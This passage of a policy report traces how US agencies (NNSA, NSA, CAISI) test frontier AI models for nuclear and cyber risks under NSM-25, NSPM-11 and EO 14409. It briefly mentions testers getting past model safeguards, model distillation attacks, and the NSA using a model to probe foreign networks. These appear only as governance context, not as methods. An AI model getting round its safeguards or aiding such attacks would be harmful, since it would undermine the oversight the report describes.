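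In the summer of 2026, NNSA authorized its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, set up with Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The agency intended it for scientific work and did not mention testing companies' models. But it could help with such testing, because tests that use restricted data need computers approved to hold it, and a cloud service is easier to expand than a room full of government machines.

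Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, explained at the time why the agency wanted to use the cloud. For 30 years its need to simulate nuclear explosions had made it a leading customer for supercomputers, but private investment in AI now far exceeded the government's. He said NNSA could no longer live with procurement cycles of five to seven years. If it took that long to buy a computer, it would be testing models that companies had long since replaced.

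NNSA also needs people who understand both weapons and AI. The Department of Energy's April 2026 budget request, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, includes plans to develop and keep experts who can carry out "timely evaluations" of frontier models. They would assess the models' radiological and nuclear "knowledge, capabilities, and implications" at appropriate classification levels. NSM-25 used the same words to describe DOE's first evaluations, so the task was still in DOE's written plans 15 months into the Trump administration.

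Most of this work falls under a programme called Nuclear Threat Science, which the budget request describes as NNSA's lead for understanding how AI changes the threat from weapons of mass destruction. NNSA asked for $200.1 million for the programme, up from $148.0 million. The increase is more than five times CAISI's regular yearly budget, but NNSA cannot spend it unless Congress approves it. The programme also studies improvised bombs, stolen foreign weapons and new reactor designs, and the request gives no separate figure for AI.

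The request also describes broader research, through which NNSA wants to learn whether AI tools could weaken the current rules for protecting nuclear information, for instance by making public computer codes more useful to an adversary. Testing a model on its own might miss this danger, because it comes from combining the model with other software.

### Other developers and the Genesis Mission

Other developers may have had similar tests without announcing them. CAISI's agreements with companies allow testing in classified environments, and under the 2024 agreement Commerce was to negotiate access for DOE too. Anthropic said it would share its approach to the classifier through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so others could copy it. It is unclear whether any did.

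DOE's better-known agreements with AI companies have a different purpose. Most come under the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. According to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*, the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade by giving scientists AI systems. DOE's plan for the mission lists 26 challenges in energy, science and national security. In one of the first projects, Idaho National Laboratory and Nvidia are using AI to speed up the design, licensing and operation of nuclear reactors.

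The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the partners, but the list is not a set of safety-testing agreements. DOE's separate agreement with OpenAI, for example, is about helping scientists make discoveries faster, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy*.

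NNSA's part in Genesis is also mainly about using AI. In December 2025 it asked companies and universities for ideas on developing AI, running it in classified environments and preparing training data, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported. Congress had earlier given NNSA $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI", according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. That wording plainly covers a laboratory's use of AI in its own weapons work, but it is less clear whether it covers checking what a commercial chatbot could teach a terrorist.

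Genesis could still make testing easier. It gives companies a reason to set up secure access for the laboratories, and once a model is running in a classified environment for research, NNSA's testers would not have to arrange the transfer from scratch. Scientists who use the model every day might also notice abilities that a formal test had missed. But they would be using it for their own work, and nobody would necessarily ask them to report what it could do for an enemy. The department also has a conflict of interest, because if it depends on a company's model, it has less reason to look hard for faults in it.

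### Chemical and biological weapons

In the second half of 2024, official documents described DOE's role in chemical and biological testing in three ways. In the August agreement with Commerce, DOE intended to "perform" both open and secret tests, but to "lead" only the nuclear ones. In October, NSM-25 assigned the secret tests to "the United States Government". A day later, the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) described the department's task as coordinating assessments of these threats across the government.

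The White House was more cautious than the departments had been. DOE was already planning to run secret tests, but in NSM-25 the White House asked for a roadmap before committing anyone to them. DOE, DHS and AISI were to work out which tests were worth running and on what scale, how to protect sensitive information, and how to sustain the methods. DHS would then advise on whether proposed tests were feasible, what the results meant, and how to reduce the risks.

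Involving all three made sense. A model's advice about a pathogen may come straight from a published journal, so testers can often check it without a clearance, but they need information about threats to judge whether the advice would make a real attack more likely. DHS had that information, AISI had access to the models, and DOE had secure laboratories. For nuclear weapons, NNSA alone could provide most of the necessary expertise.

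This arrangement was flawed because each agency could wait for the others. If AISI's open tests had shown that a new model was unusually good at practical virology, three agencies would have had a reason to act, but no deadline would have required any of them to do so.

DOE's Bioassurance Program, run by NNSA, had also lost its funding by then. It received $20 million in fiscal year 2023 and nothing in 2024, and the Biden administration requested nothing for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The White House was therefore asking DOE to build a new biological testing capability a few months after proposing no money for one of the department's existing biological programmes, although the laboratories still had biologists and could draw on other programmes.

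The roadmap was due on 22 May 2025 and the pilot project for classified tests on 21 July 2025. It is unclear whether the agencies completed either. They may have finished both in secret, abandoned both after the change of administration, or continued the work under another name. The roadmap was meant for the national security adviser, and NSM-25 did not require anyone to publish it. Because the pilot's tests were to be classified, it could also run for years without an announcement.

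A working pilot would need staff and money, though, and even secret programmes usually leave some trace in a budget. NNSA's 2026 budget request openly mentions evaluating what frontier models know about nuclear and radiological matters, but that passage does not cover chemistry or biology. This weakly suggests that NNSA was not running a large pilot, but another part of DOE could have hosted one or paid for it under a more general heading.

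AISI published some results for Sonnet and o1, so the public at least knows that open testing for biological risks went ahead. Those tests could not show whether a model's answers matched classified knowledge about past weapons programmes or supplied something that a known group was missing. The secret tests were supposed to check both.

### What remained after June 2026

When Trump rescinded NSM-25, DOE lost its presidential instructions but kept its legal powers. The orders that replaced the memorandum do not seem to assign nuclear or biological testing to anyone else. The table shows what the department could still rely on.

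| Task | What ended with NSM-25 | What DOE could still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological tests | The order to test, and the 30-day limit for a first evaluation | Its own statutes, money from Congress and companies' consent |
| Sharing results with Commerce | The 30-day deadline | The 2024 agreement, unless a department has withdrawn |
| Secret chemical and biological tests | The orders for a roadmap and a pilot | The 2024 agreement, in which DOE said it intended to run such tests |
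| Nuclear assessment for the President | The yearly duty | The ordinary freedom to send the White House a report |

NNSA could therefore keep testing models without a new order. It had tested Claude for six months before NSM-25 existed, and in its 2026 budget request it treats such evaluations as part of its normal work against nuclear threats. It is unclear whether the work with Anthropic continued through the company's dispute with the administration that year.

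NSPM-11, which replaced NSM-25, gave DOE a new task involving AI companies. DOE, the Pentagon and the intelligence community had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure advanced AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The partnerships include sharing intelligence about threats, vetting staff, protecting data centres and holding joint red-team exercises. NNSA could perhaps use such an exercise to question a model about nuclear weapons. But the stated aim is to secure the technology, so the exercises may just as well consist of attempts to break into the company's computers.

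The list of officials at the top of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) includes the Secretary of Energy but not the Secretary of Commerce. Commerce's link to DOE's tests now depends mostly on the 2024 agreement and the TRAINS Taskforce, where the two departments meet.

NIST signed another agreement with DOE in August 2026, this one with the department's Office of Science. It covers work for the Genesis Mission in fields such as quantum science, biotechnology and materials (Bennet, 2026, *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*). Bennet does not mention safety testing under the new agreement or suggest that it replaces the old one.

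A congressional reorganization of the testing office could disrupt the 2024 agreement. DOE made the agreement with NIST, so it was unaffected when AISI became CAISI and later CAISSI. But neither party can transfer it without the other's written consent. The House bill would let the Commerce Secretary study moving the office out of NIST. If the office moved, DOE would have to agree to the transfer or negotiate a new arrangement.

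## The National Security Agency and the intelligence community

Like the Department of Energy, the NSA had until 21 February 2025 to become able to test frontier models in secret. There is a fairly detailed public account of NNSA's nuclear work with Anthropic, but almost no public record of the NSA's cyber tests from before June 2026.

NSM-25 also required the intelligence agencies to find out how foreign governments might steal or sabotage American AI. This work had little to do with testing models for what they could do to a computer network, since it looked at what foreign governments were doing to the companies that built them. The two are easily confused because the NSA is both a spy agency and a tester.

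### The cyber tests

The testing order covered both detecting and producing cyber threats, so the NSA had to look at defence as well as attack. To judge how much a misused model would speed up an attack, it could time skilled operators on the same task with and without the model. If a team needed 40 hours to break into a replica of a military network without the model and ten hours with it, the model would have made the attack four times faster. The NSA would want to keep both the replica and the 40-hour figure secret, because an enemy could learn from them how well the network is defended and how fast American operators work.

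The agency had some of what it needed by late 2024, when its experts helped AISI with the open cyber tests of o1. Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, cites press reports in its overview *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the agency's AI Security Center was working with CAISI on evaluations by mid-2026. None of this shows that the NSA had a working set of classified tests by February 2025. It may have had one without disclosing it, since NSM-25 required no announcement.

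The best clue to whether the NSA had already built such tests came in June 2026, when Trump's EO 14409 ordered it to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models (Breaking Defense, 2026). Biden had ordered something similar for February 2025, so the new order suggests that the tests did not yet exist. But the new benchmark also has to help the NSA's director decide which models the order's voluntary review covers. That requires a cut-off, which tests meant only to inform AISI would not have needed. The White House could therefore have wanted a new benchmark even if the NSA already had good tests.

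In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He described many conversations with frontier companies but did not name them, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He also did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving it for security tests. The difference matters for secret work because an agency that types questions into a company's service may reveal them to the company.

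The NSA was already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally by then. According to Defense One's summary of New York Times reporting, the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An NSA team doing this learns much of what the classified tests were supposed to measure. But the team's purpose is to see what the model can do for the NSA, and since Trump rescinded NSM-25, no presidential rule has required the agency to send such findings to CAISI within 30 days.

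The agency's two missions can also conflict. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the manufacturer needs to know about it to fix it, but the NSA may want to use it for spying. The government weighs such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A bill described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would have the NSA's director evaluate whether this process identifies AI vulnerabilities well enough, and report to Congress. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others would prefer a civilian agency to evaluate models. Their concern about the conflict of interest is reasonable, but a civilian office would still need the NSA's help to judge whether a model's attack would work against a well-defended network.

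### What Congress wrote into law

Congress wrote the AI Security Center into law in December 2024, two months after NSM-25. The NSA had set up the Center in September 2023 inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with industry. The new law barred the NSA from closing the AI Security Center for at least three years, as Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions* (2024) reported. After that, the NSA director would have to send the intelligence committees a written justification at least six months before closing it.

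*FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, gives the Center two specific functions. The Center must write guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", meaning techniques for extracting information about an AI system or learning to manipulate it in order to subvert it. It must also promote the secure adoption of AI by defence contractors and by the managers of national security systems, the government computers used for classified, military and intelligence work.

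Both functions protect AI systems from attackers, whereas the testing Biden ordered was meant to protect networks from attackers who use AI. The statute allows the Center any other function that the director considers appropriate, so the tests were lawful, but Congress did not require them. Under this law, the NSA must explain itself to Congress before it closes the Center, but it could stop testing frontier models without telling anyone.

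The version some senators proposed in June 2024, summarised in AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), would have required the Center to coordinate with NIST and provide a test-bed where qualified researchers could work on companies' proprietary models. The enacted section includes neither requirement. The Senate Intelligence Committee revived the test-bed idea in its August 2026 bill, which would make the Center offer one to private and academic researchers for AI security work, including "pre-deployment testing of AI models". This provision would help outsiders test models but would not require the NSA to test them.

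In December 2025 Congress added a duty to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. Under the amendment, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the NSA's director has to identify:

- weaknesses in advanced AI that a hostile state could use for theft or sabotage
- the parts of the supply chain and development process that would help such a state most if it got into them
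- ways for the owners of the technology to detect an attack, respond and recover.

While preparing this guidance, the director may work with willing companies on "artificial intelligence model safety and security" and lend them computing power. This permission comes closest to a legal basis for joint tests, but it applies only while the director is preparing the guidance.

Most of what the Center has published is also guidance. Its first unclassified paper, in 2024, was about deploying AI systems securely, and in May 2025 it issued joint advice on protecting the data used to train and run them. According to the NSA's list of its AI publications, in December 2025 the NSA, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and others published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. These papers fit a separate order in NSM-25, which asked the NSA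 and other agencies to publish unclassified guidance on AI vulnerabilities where appropriate, and to examine AI in critical infrastructure. But the agencies had been issuing such guidance since at least November 2023, so it's hard to credit the memorandum for these papers.

The Center is now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*. Its NSA page describes countering weaknesses in AI systems, partnerships with industry and best practices for security. The page does not mention classified tests of how a model could help a hacker.

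### Foreign spies and American developers

Section 3.2 of NSM-25, "Protecting United States AI from Foreign Intelligence Threats", lists the methods that foreign states have used to obtain American science: research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage. R Street read the section at the time as a measure against foreign adversaries who were targeting American AI. The memorandum's public text contains no order from Biden for the spy agencies to watch American AI companies.

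The confusion may come from the White House fact sheet, which promised "collection on our competitors' operations against our AI sector". A reader who overlooks the words "our competitors' operations against" could take this to mean collection on the US AI sector itself.

If a foreign service recruited an engineer at an AI company to copy a model's weights, the intelligence agencies would try to learn about the plot by spying on the service, and the FBI could investigate the engineer. Neither would need to know how capable the company's next model was. To learn that, the government relied on AISI's voluntary tests and, until January 2025, on the reports that companies sent to Commerce. The separation isn't perfect, because an agency that listens to foreign spies will sometimes overhear information about the American company they are targeting. But the agency's own target is still abroad,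 and the company is the victim of the operation.

Foreign investors can sometimes get AI secrets without stealing them, by legally buying a share in the company that holds them. In the memorandum, President Biden therefore asked the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such deals for security risks, to consider whether a purchase would expose a company's training techniques, model weights or other knowledge needed to build powerful AI.

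One of the two deadlines in Section 3.2 was 22 January 2025. By then, the National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to review the President's intelligence priorities and the framework that ranks topics for the agencies, and recommend changes that would help the agencies spot foreign threats to American AI and related industries such as chip design. The date fell two days after Trump's inauguration, so Biden's staff had to finish early or leave the work to their successors. It is unclear whether either group finished it.

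By the other deadline, 22 April 2025, the Director's office had to identify the "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise them. A node might be a factory that makes an essential chip, or a software library that many developers depend on. The Departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were to help, and then take whatever lawful steps they could to reduce the risks.

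The White House did not have to publish the list, because adversaries could have used it to choose targets. It is unclear whether the agencies completed it. Eight months after the deadline, Congress told the NSA to identify sensitive parts of the supply chain. Congress may have thought the earlier work was inadequate, or it may equally have wanted a version that the NSA could share with companies.

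### The classified annex

Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said on the day of publication that NSM-25 made threats against the AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority, and that the government would put more people and money into countering them. The public text only orders a review of the priorities, with recommendations to follow. The secret annex may have raised the priority directly, or Sullivan may have been describing the result he expected from the review.

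The public text gives only one of the annex's subjects, countering adversaries' use of AI. The annex also contained orders, since the public text required the departments to report to the President on their tasks under it. Nobody outside government knows how many orders there were, which agencies received them, or when they had to be carried out.

Any judgment about gaps in NSM-25 therefore applies only to the public text. The annex could have named one agency to run secret biological tests, given the NSA a time limit for its cyber tests, or told a specific office to warn companies about foreign spies. But the annex had the same legal limits as the rest of the memorandum, so it could not lawfully have given an intelligence agency a power over American companies that a statute denied that agency.

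In NSPM-11 the White House rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and promised a new classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the annex was ready on time. Until it was, the agencies presumably relied on their ordinary powers and on any intelligence priorities already in force.

### The AI National Security Coordination Group

NSM-25 also created a committee that sounds as though it ought to have settled disputes over frontier models. The AI National Security Coordination Group had to form by 8 December 2024. Its named members were the chief AI officers of:

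- the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security
- the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees spending and management across the executive branch
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and the NSA
- the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and maps.

The officers from Defense and the Director's office were to be co-chairs. Commerce, which housed the office that dealt with developers, was not on the list. Any member of the Committee on National Security Systems, an older body that sets security policy for those systems, could also send its chief AI officer as a full member, so Commerce could join only if it belonged to that committee.

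Commerce's absence makes sense because the group dealt with AI on the government's own national security systems, not with whether a commercial model could help a terrorist. It had to consider how to harmonize the rules for developing, approving, buying, using and evaluating AI on those systems, which might mean writing common training or finding a faster way to buy software. By 22 January 2025 it also had to set up a committee on recruiting AI specialists, and by 24 October 2025 it had to send the national security adviser a joint report.

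Even so, leaving Commerce out had a drawback. AISI was learning how easily testers could get past the safeguards of new models, which would interest any agency about to install one on a secret network. The memorandum allowed AISI to share such findings with other agencies "as appropriate", but did not include it in the meetings of the agencies buying the models.

There is no public evidence that the group ever met. It had six weeks to form under Biden, and its members could have met in secret or by telephone without a public record. It is also unclear whether they sent the October 2025 report.

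Similar bodies were already doing parts of the new group's work. The intelligence community's chief AI officer led a council drawn from all 18 of its organizations, and that council was drafting a directive on deploying AI, according to Executive Gov (2024). The CAIO Council's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council* describes another forum, which covers the whole federal government and includes the Director's office. The new group added a place for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the civilian security departments to agree on common rules.

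Trump did not re-create the Coordination Group. In NSPM-11, he gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget 90 days to issue a policy for AI on national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out how that committee works and the role of the NSA's director as "National Manager" for the security of those systems. The new arrangement is probably stronger, because the committee and the budget office must issue a policy, whereas the Coordination Group only had to consider ways to harmonize existing policies.

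### What NSPM-11 asks the agencies to watch

In the published intelligence orders, NSM-25 mainly directed the agencies to look for foreign operations against American AI. In NSPM-11, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize foreign AI itself, including its chips, data, models and uses, and other governments' AI policies, where these threaten American security or competitiveness. The State Department must develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies.

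| | NSM-25, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject of collection | Foreign operations against American AI | Foreign AI technologies, uses and policies |
| Deadline for that work | Review of priorities by 22 January 2025 | None |
| Weak points in the supply chain | List by 22 April 2025 | No equivalent list |
| Help for developers | "Appropriate Government assistance", as a general policy | Partnerships with willing companies by 3 October 2026 |
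| Common rules for AI on national security systems | Coordination Group to consider them | Policy due by 3 September 2026 |
| Classified annex | Accompanied the memorandum | Due by 3 September 2026 |

The new collection order could fill a gap in CAISI's work on Chinese models. CAISI cannot test a model that a foreign military keeps to itself, and intelligence may be the only way to learn that such a model exists. But NSPM-11 does not mention CAISI or require the Director to share findings with it.

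The change may be smaller than the public texts suggest, since Biden's annex already covered adversaries' use of AI. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had defended NSM-25's deadlines, found "more continuity than change" in the new policy. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, saw a clearer break. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen argues that Biden sent frontier model testing through NIST, while Trump brings testing in-house and makes it part of the government's contracts with companies.

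Nguyen is right about the emphasis. NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security by 3 October 2026. But NSM-25 had also left each agency to test the systems it wanted to use, and had given the secret cyber and nuclear tests to agencies other than NIST. The larger difference is that NSPM-11 does not order any agency to test what a criminal or terrorist could do with a commercial model. The White House addressed that question in EO 14409, but only for cyber risks.

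The Senate Intelligence Committee, whose members see classified intelligence, publicly summarized the foreign threat in August 2026. It reported that adversary countries had used American AI, or acquired it illicitly, to run influence and hacking campaigns, develop weapons and improve surveillance. It did not connect these findings with NSM-25, so they don't show whether the memorandum led the agencies to collect more.

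### Warning the developers

On the day Biden signed NSM-25, the White House said agencies would give developers "timely" cybersecurity and counterintelligence information to help them protect their work. Section 3.2 of the memorandum makes it policy to provide "appropriate Government assistance" to people outside government "as necessary", but contains no order in the White House's terms. It doesn't make any agency responsible for that assistance or set a deadline for it.

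By December 2024, officials at the NSA's AI Security Center wanted to build relationships with leading AI companies to stop foreign countries from stealing or tampering with the companies' models, Federal News Network reported. Senators had proposed requiring the government to brief AI vendors on threats, but the proposal never took effect in that form, according to AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Title V, Section 504*.

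Almost two years later, the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that it had "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in the government's work with leading AI firms on counterintelligence. This is the strongest public evidence about what became of the 2024 promise. Companies may still have received warnings in secret briefings, and the committee did not say who had complained. But the committee is unlikely to have kept hearing about a gap if the warnings had been regular and useful.

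Companies now face the threat of distillation, in which an attacker sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This lets the attacker copy some of the original's abilities without obtaining its weights. Guarding the computers that hold the weights does not prevent this, because the attacker uses the model as a customer, often through many accounts. The company may notice odd traffic without knowing who is behind it, and an intelligence agency may know of a foreign developer's plan without knowing which accounts it is using, so each needs the other's information.

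NSPM-11 lists malicious distillation among the threats that its partnerships with companies should help prevent. It assigns the NSA's part of this work to the AI Security Center. Companies that join may also get technical support similar to what the government gives defence contractors. NSM-25 sent its safety warnings mainly through one office, but under NSPM-11 a company could hear about the same threat from the NSA, the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, because they have to coordinate their approaches only "when practicable".

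The Senate committee's bill would add a three-year pilot in which the AI Security Center shares intelligence with frontier developers. In the accompanying report, the committee directs the FBI's counterintelligence division and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates the government's work against foreign spies, to brief AI companies and researchers. The committee also recommends faster security clearances or "one-time read-ins" to particular secrets, so that people at AI companies could see intelligence about who is trying to steal from them.

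The FBI and the counterintelligence center would also ask companies to report break-ins, sabotage of training data, distillation attempts and malicious uses of their products by foreign adversaries. This would bring the intelligence agencies closer to American developers than anything in NSM-25's public text, because a company might have to look closely at its own customers to answer. The committee wants the reporting to be voluntary and to use existing systems that give companies legal protection when they share information.

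In July 2026, national cyber director Sean Cairncross announced a separate AI and cybersecurity coordination group, in which AI developers and the operators of essential services share the software vulnerabilities they find. Despite the similar name, it has no connection with Biden's Coordination Group. It includes developers of open-source models, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), though Cairncross named no companies. ICT Business' *US Launches AI Threat Coordination Group* calls it Gold Eagle. The group can help a hospital or a bank repair its software before an attack, but it is of limited use to an AI company that needs to know whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of its engineers.

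## How the memorandum lost force and what replaced it

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for NSM-25, but he left the memorandum in force for another 501 days. Then he signed two replacements in one week. EO 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review of how well AI models can hack. NSPM-11, of 5 June, rescinded NSM-25 and gave the defence and intelligence agencies new instructions. Together they made the NSA much more important and left no public presidential order covering the testing of AI models for nuclear, chemical and biological risks.

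### NSM-25 under Trump

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service. This did not rescind NSM-25, which Biden had signed as a separate directive. But Order 14148 also gave the national security adviser 45 days, until 6 March 2025, to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. On 23 January, in Executive Order 14179, Trump also told his advisers to review what officials had done under Order 14110, which included writing NSM-25. Neither review led Trump to rescind the memorandum. It is unclear whether anyone recommended keeping it or the White House had no replacement ready.

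NSM-25 was in force for 589 days, and Biden was President for the first 88. The last one-off deadline in section 3.3 passed seven weeks before Trump rescinded the memorandum, so the rescission mainly ended standing duties. CAISI lost its presidential mandate as the primary contact for developers, other agencies no longer had to send it their test results within 30 days, and neither CAISI nor DOE still had to send the President a yearly report.

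It is unclear whether agencies delivered the reports and reviews due in 2025, from the review of intelligence priorities in January to the Coordination Group's joint report in October. Since 5 June 2026, the memorandum has not required anyone to deliver any that are outstanding.

### The AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179 also called for an action plan, which the White House released in July 2025. Its three pillars, according to a later White House fact sheet, were faster innovation, American AI infrastructure and international AI diplomacy. The plan consisted of recommendations, and it recommended much the same arrangement for testing as NSM-25. CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers. Agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons would help. CAISI would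 also work with the national security agencies to build and update tests.

The plan put CAISI in the lead even for nuclear risks, which NSM-25 had reserved for DOE. This probably made little difference, since a recommendation could not override a presidential directive still in force. But it shows that six months into Trump's term, his advisers still wanted a Commerce office in charge of testing. Less than a year later, he gave the most urgent part of that work to other agencies.

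### The order Trump almost signed in May

The new policy arose from alarm over Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, led the work. Officials considered requiring government approval of new models, and one draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

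Trump was due to sign the order in late May but cancelled the ceremony at the last minute. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and worried that it would hurt the United States in its competition with China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly told him his objections in person. The version Trump signed on 2 June was voluntary and cut the maximum review to 30 days.

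### How the cyber review works

In EO 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave the lead to the Treasury, the Pentagon acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA. They had until 1 August to set up the following process:

1. The agencies build a secret benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
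2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides. If the model qualifies, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure before other people get it.

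A developer can decline at any point. The order counts the 30-day window back from a model's release to trusted partners, which would normally come before its public release, though news reports often described the window as the 30 days before public release. If a company planned to give a model to banks and software firms on 1 November and to everyone else on 1 December, the government could have it from 2 October, 60 days before the public. The 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still be taking part.

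The Commerce Department's role is small. The lead agencies must consult it, through the director of NIST, along with several White House officials. When the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, he must consult the national cyber director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon, but not Commerce. The order does not mention CAISI.

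Leaving out CAISI was odd, given its testing record and its agreements with leading developers. The most likely explanation is that judging a cyberattack requires classified knowledge, which the NSA has and CAISI mostly lacks. But NSM-25 had addressed the same problem by having the NSA run the classified tests while AISI dealt with the company.

The reason the Treasury leads is less clear. The order also makes the department responsible for a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs. Banks are an obvious target for hackers, so the choice may reflect the Treasury's ties to the financial industry. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first for the benchmark and the Treasury first for the voluntary framework, although the order gives both tasks to all three departments.

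Under Biden's reporting rule, a company could work out whether it was covered by counting the operations used in training, but under EO 14409 it has to ask, because the threshold depends on a secret test. Outsiders also can't check whether the NSA's director treats similar models alike. The threshold is based only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerously good at virology.

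EO 14409 does not authorize compulsory licensing or government clearance of new models, but it leaves intact any powers agencies have under other laws, such as export controls.

The Congressional Research Service said the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the time was too short. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers. Like NSM-25, the order provided no new money. The Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

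The coordination group that Cairncross announced in July appears to be this clearinghouse, since it does the same work. The rest of the order is also about defence. For example, it required CISA to issue binding instructions on protecting civilian agencies' computers and the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### A framework the public can't read

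The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said the agencies had met their deadline (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House planned to discuss the framework with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but it would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

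The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays some leaked details second-hand, from an Axios report based on three sources. According to that report, the review covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights, not open-source ones. Models under review are kept in secure environments, and the company's own employees face limits on using them for the 30 days.

If the exemption is real, it leaves a serious gap, because early warning matters most for open models, which developers can't withdraw after release. EO 14409 itself doesn't distinguish open models from others. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. Secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, as the title suggests, because a smaller developer can't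 prepare for a review it knows nothing about.

The framework was still confidential on 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI chose to disclose one in early September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The public cannot compare his description with the government's findings.

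Groups on the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and soon received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), an AI researcher and critic of the industry, reported this in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* and described the disclosure as very partial. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

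Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes the fullest case against the secrecy. It argues that outside evaluations are meant to let people who did not build a model trust it, and that a hidden process can't do that. People might also suspect that a company passed because of its political connections, or failed for lack of them. The article accepts that the government should withhold anything that would help an attacker, but argues that it should publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria.

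The argument for secrecy is mostly convincing. The NSA has good reason to hide its test questions, and a published pass mark would mean little without them. But the government could, without teaching anyone to hack, explain who reviews a model, what the company hands over, how long the review takes and how the company can dispute the result.

### What NSPM-11 does

NSPM-11 is mainly about getting commercial AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. The White House organized it around four aims, which it called adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Much of NSM-25 was also about the government's own use of AI, but NSPM-11 has no equivalent of NSM-25's section 3.3, which set out a scheme for testing what outsiders could do with a commercial model.

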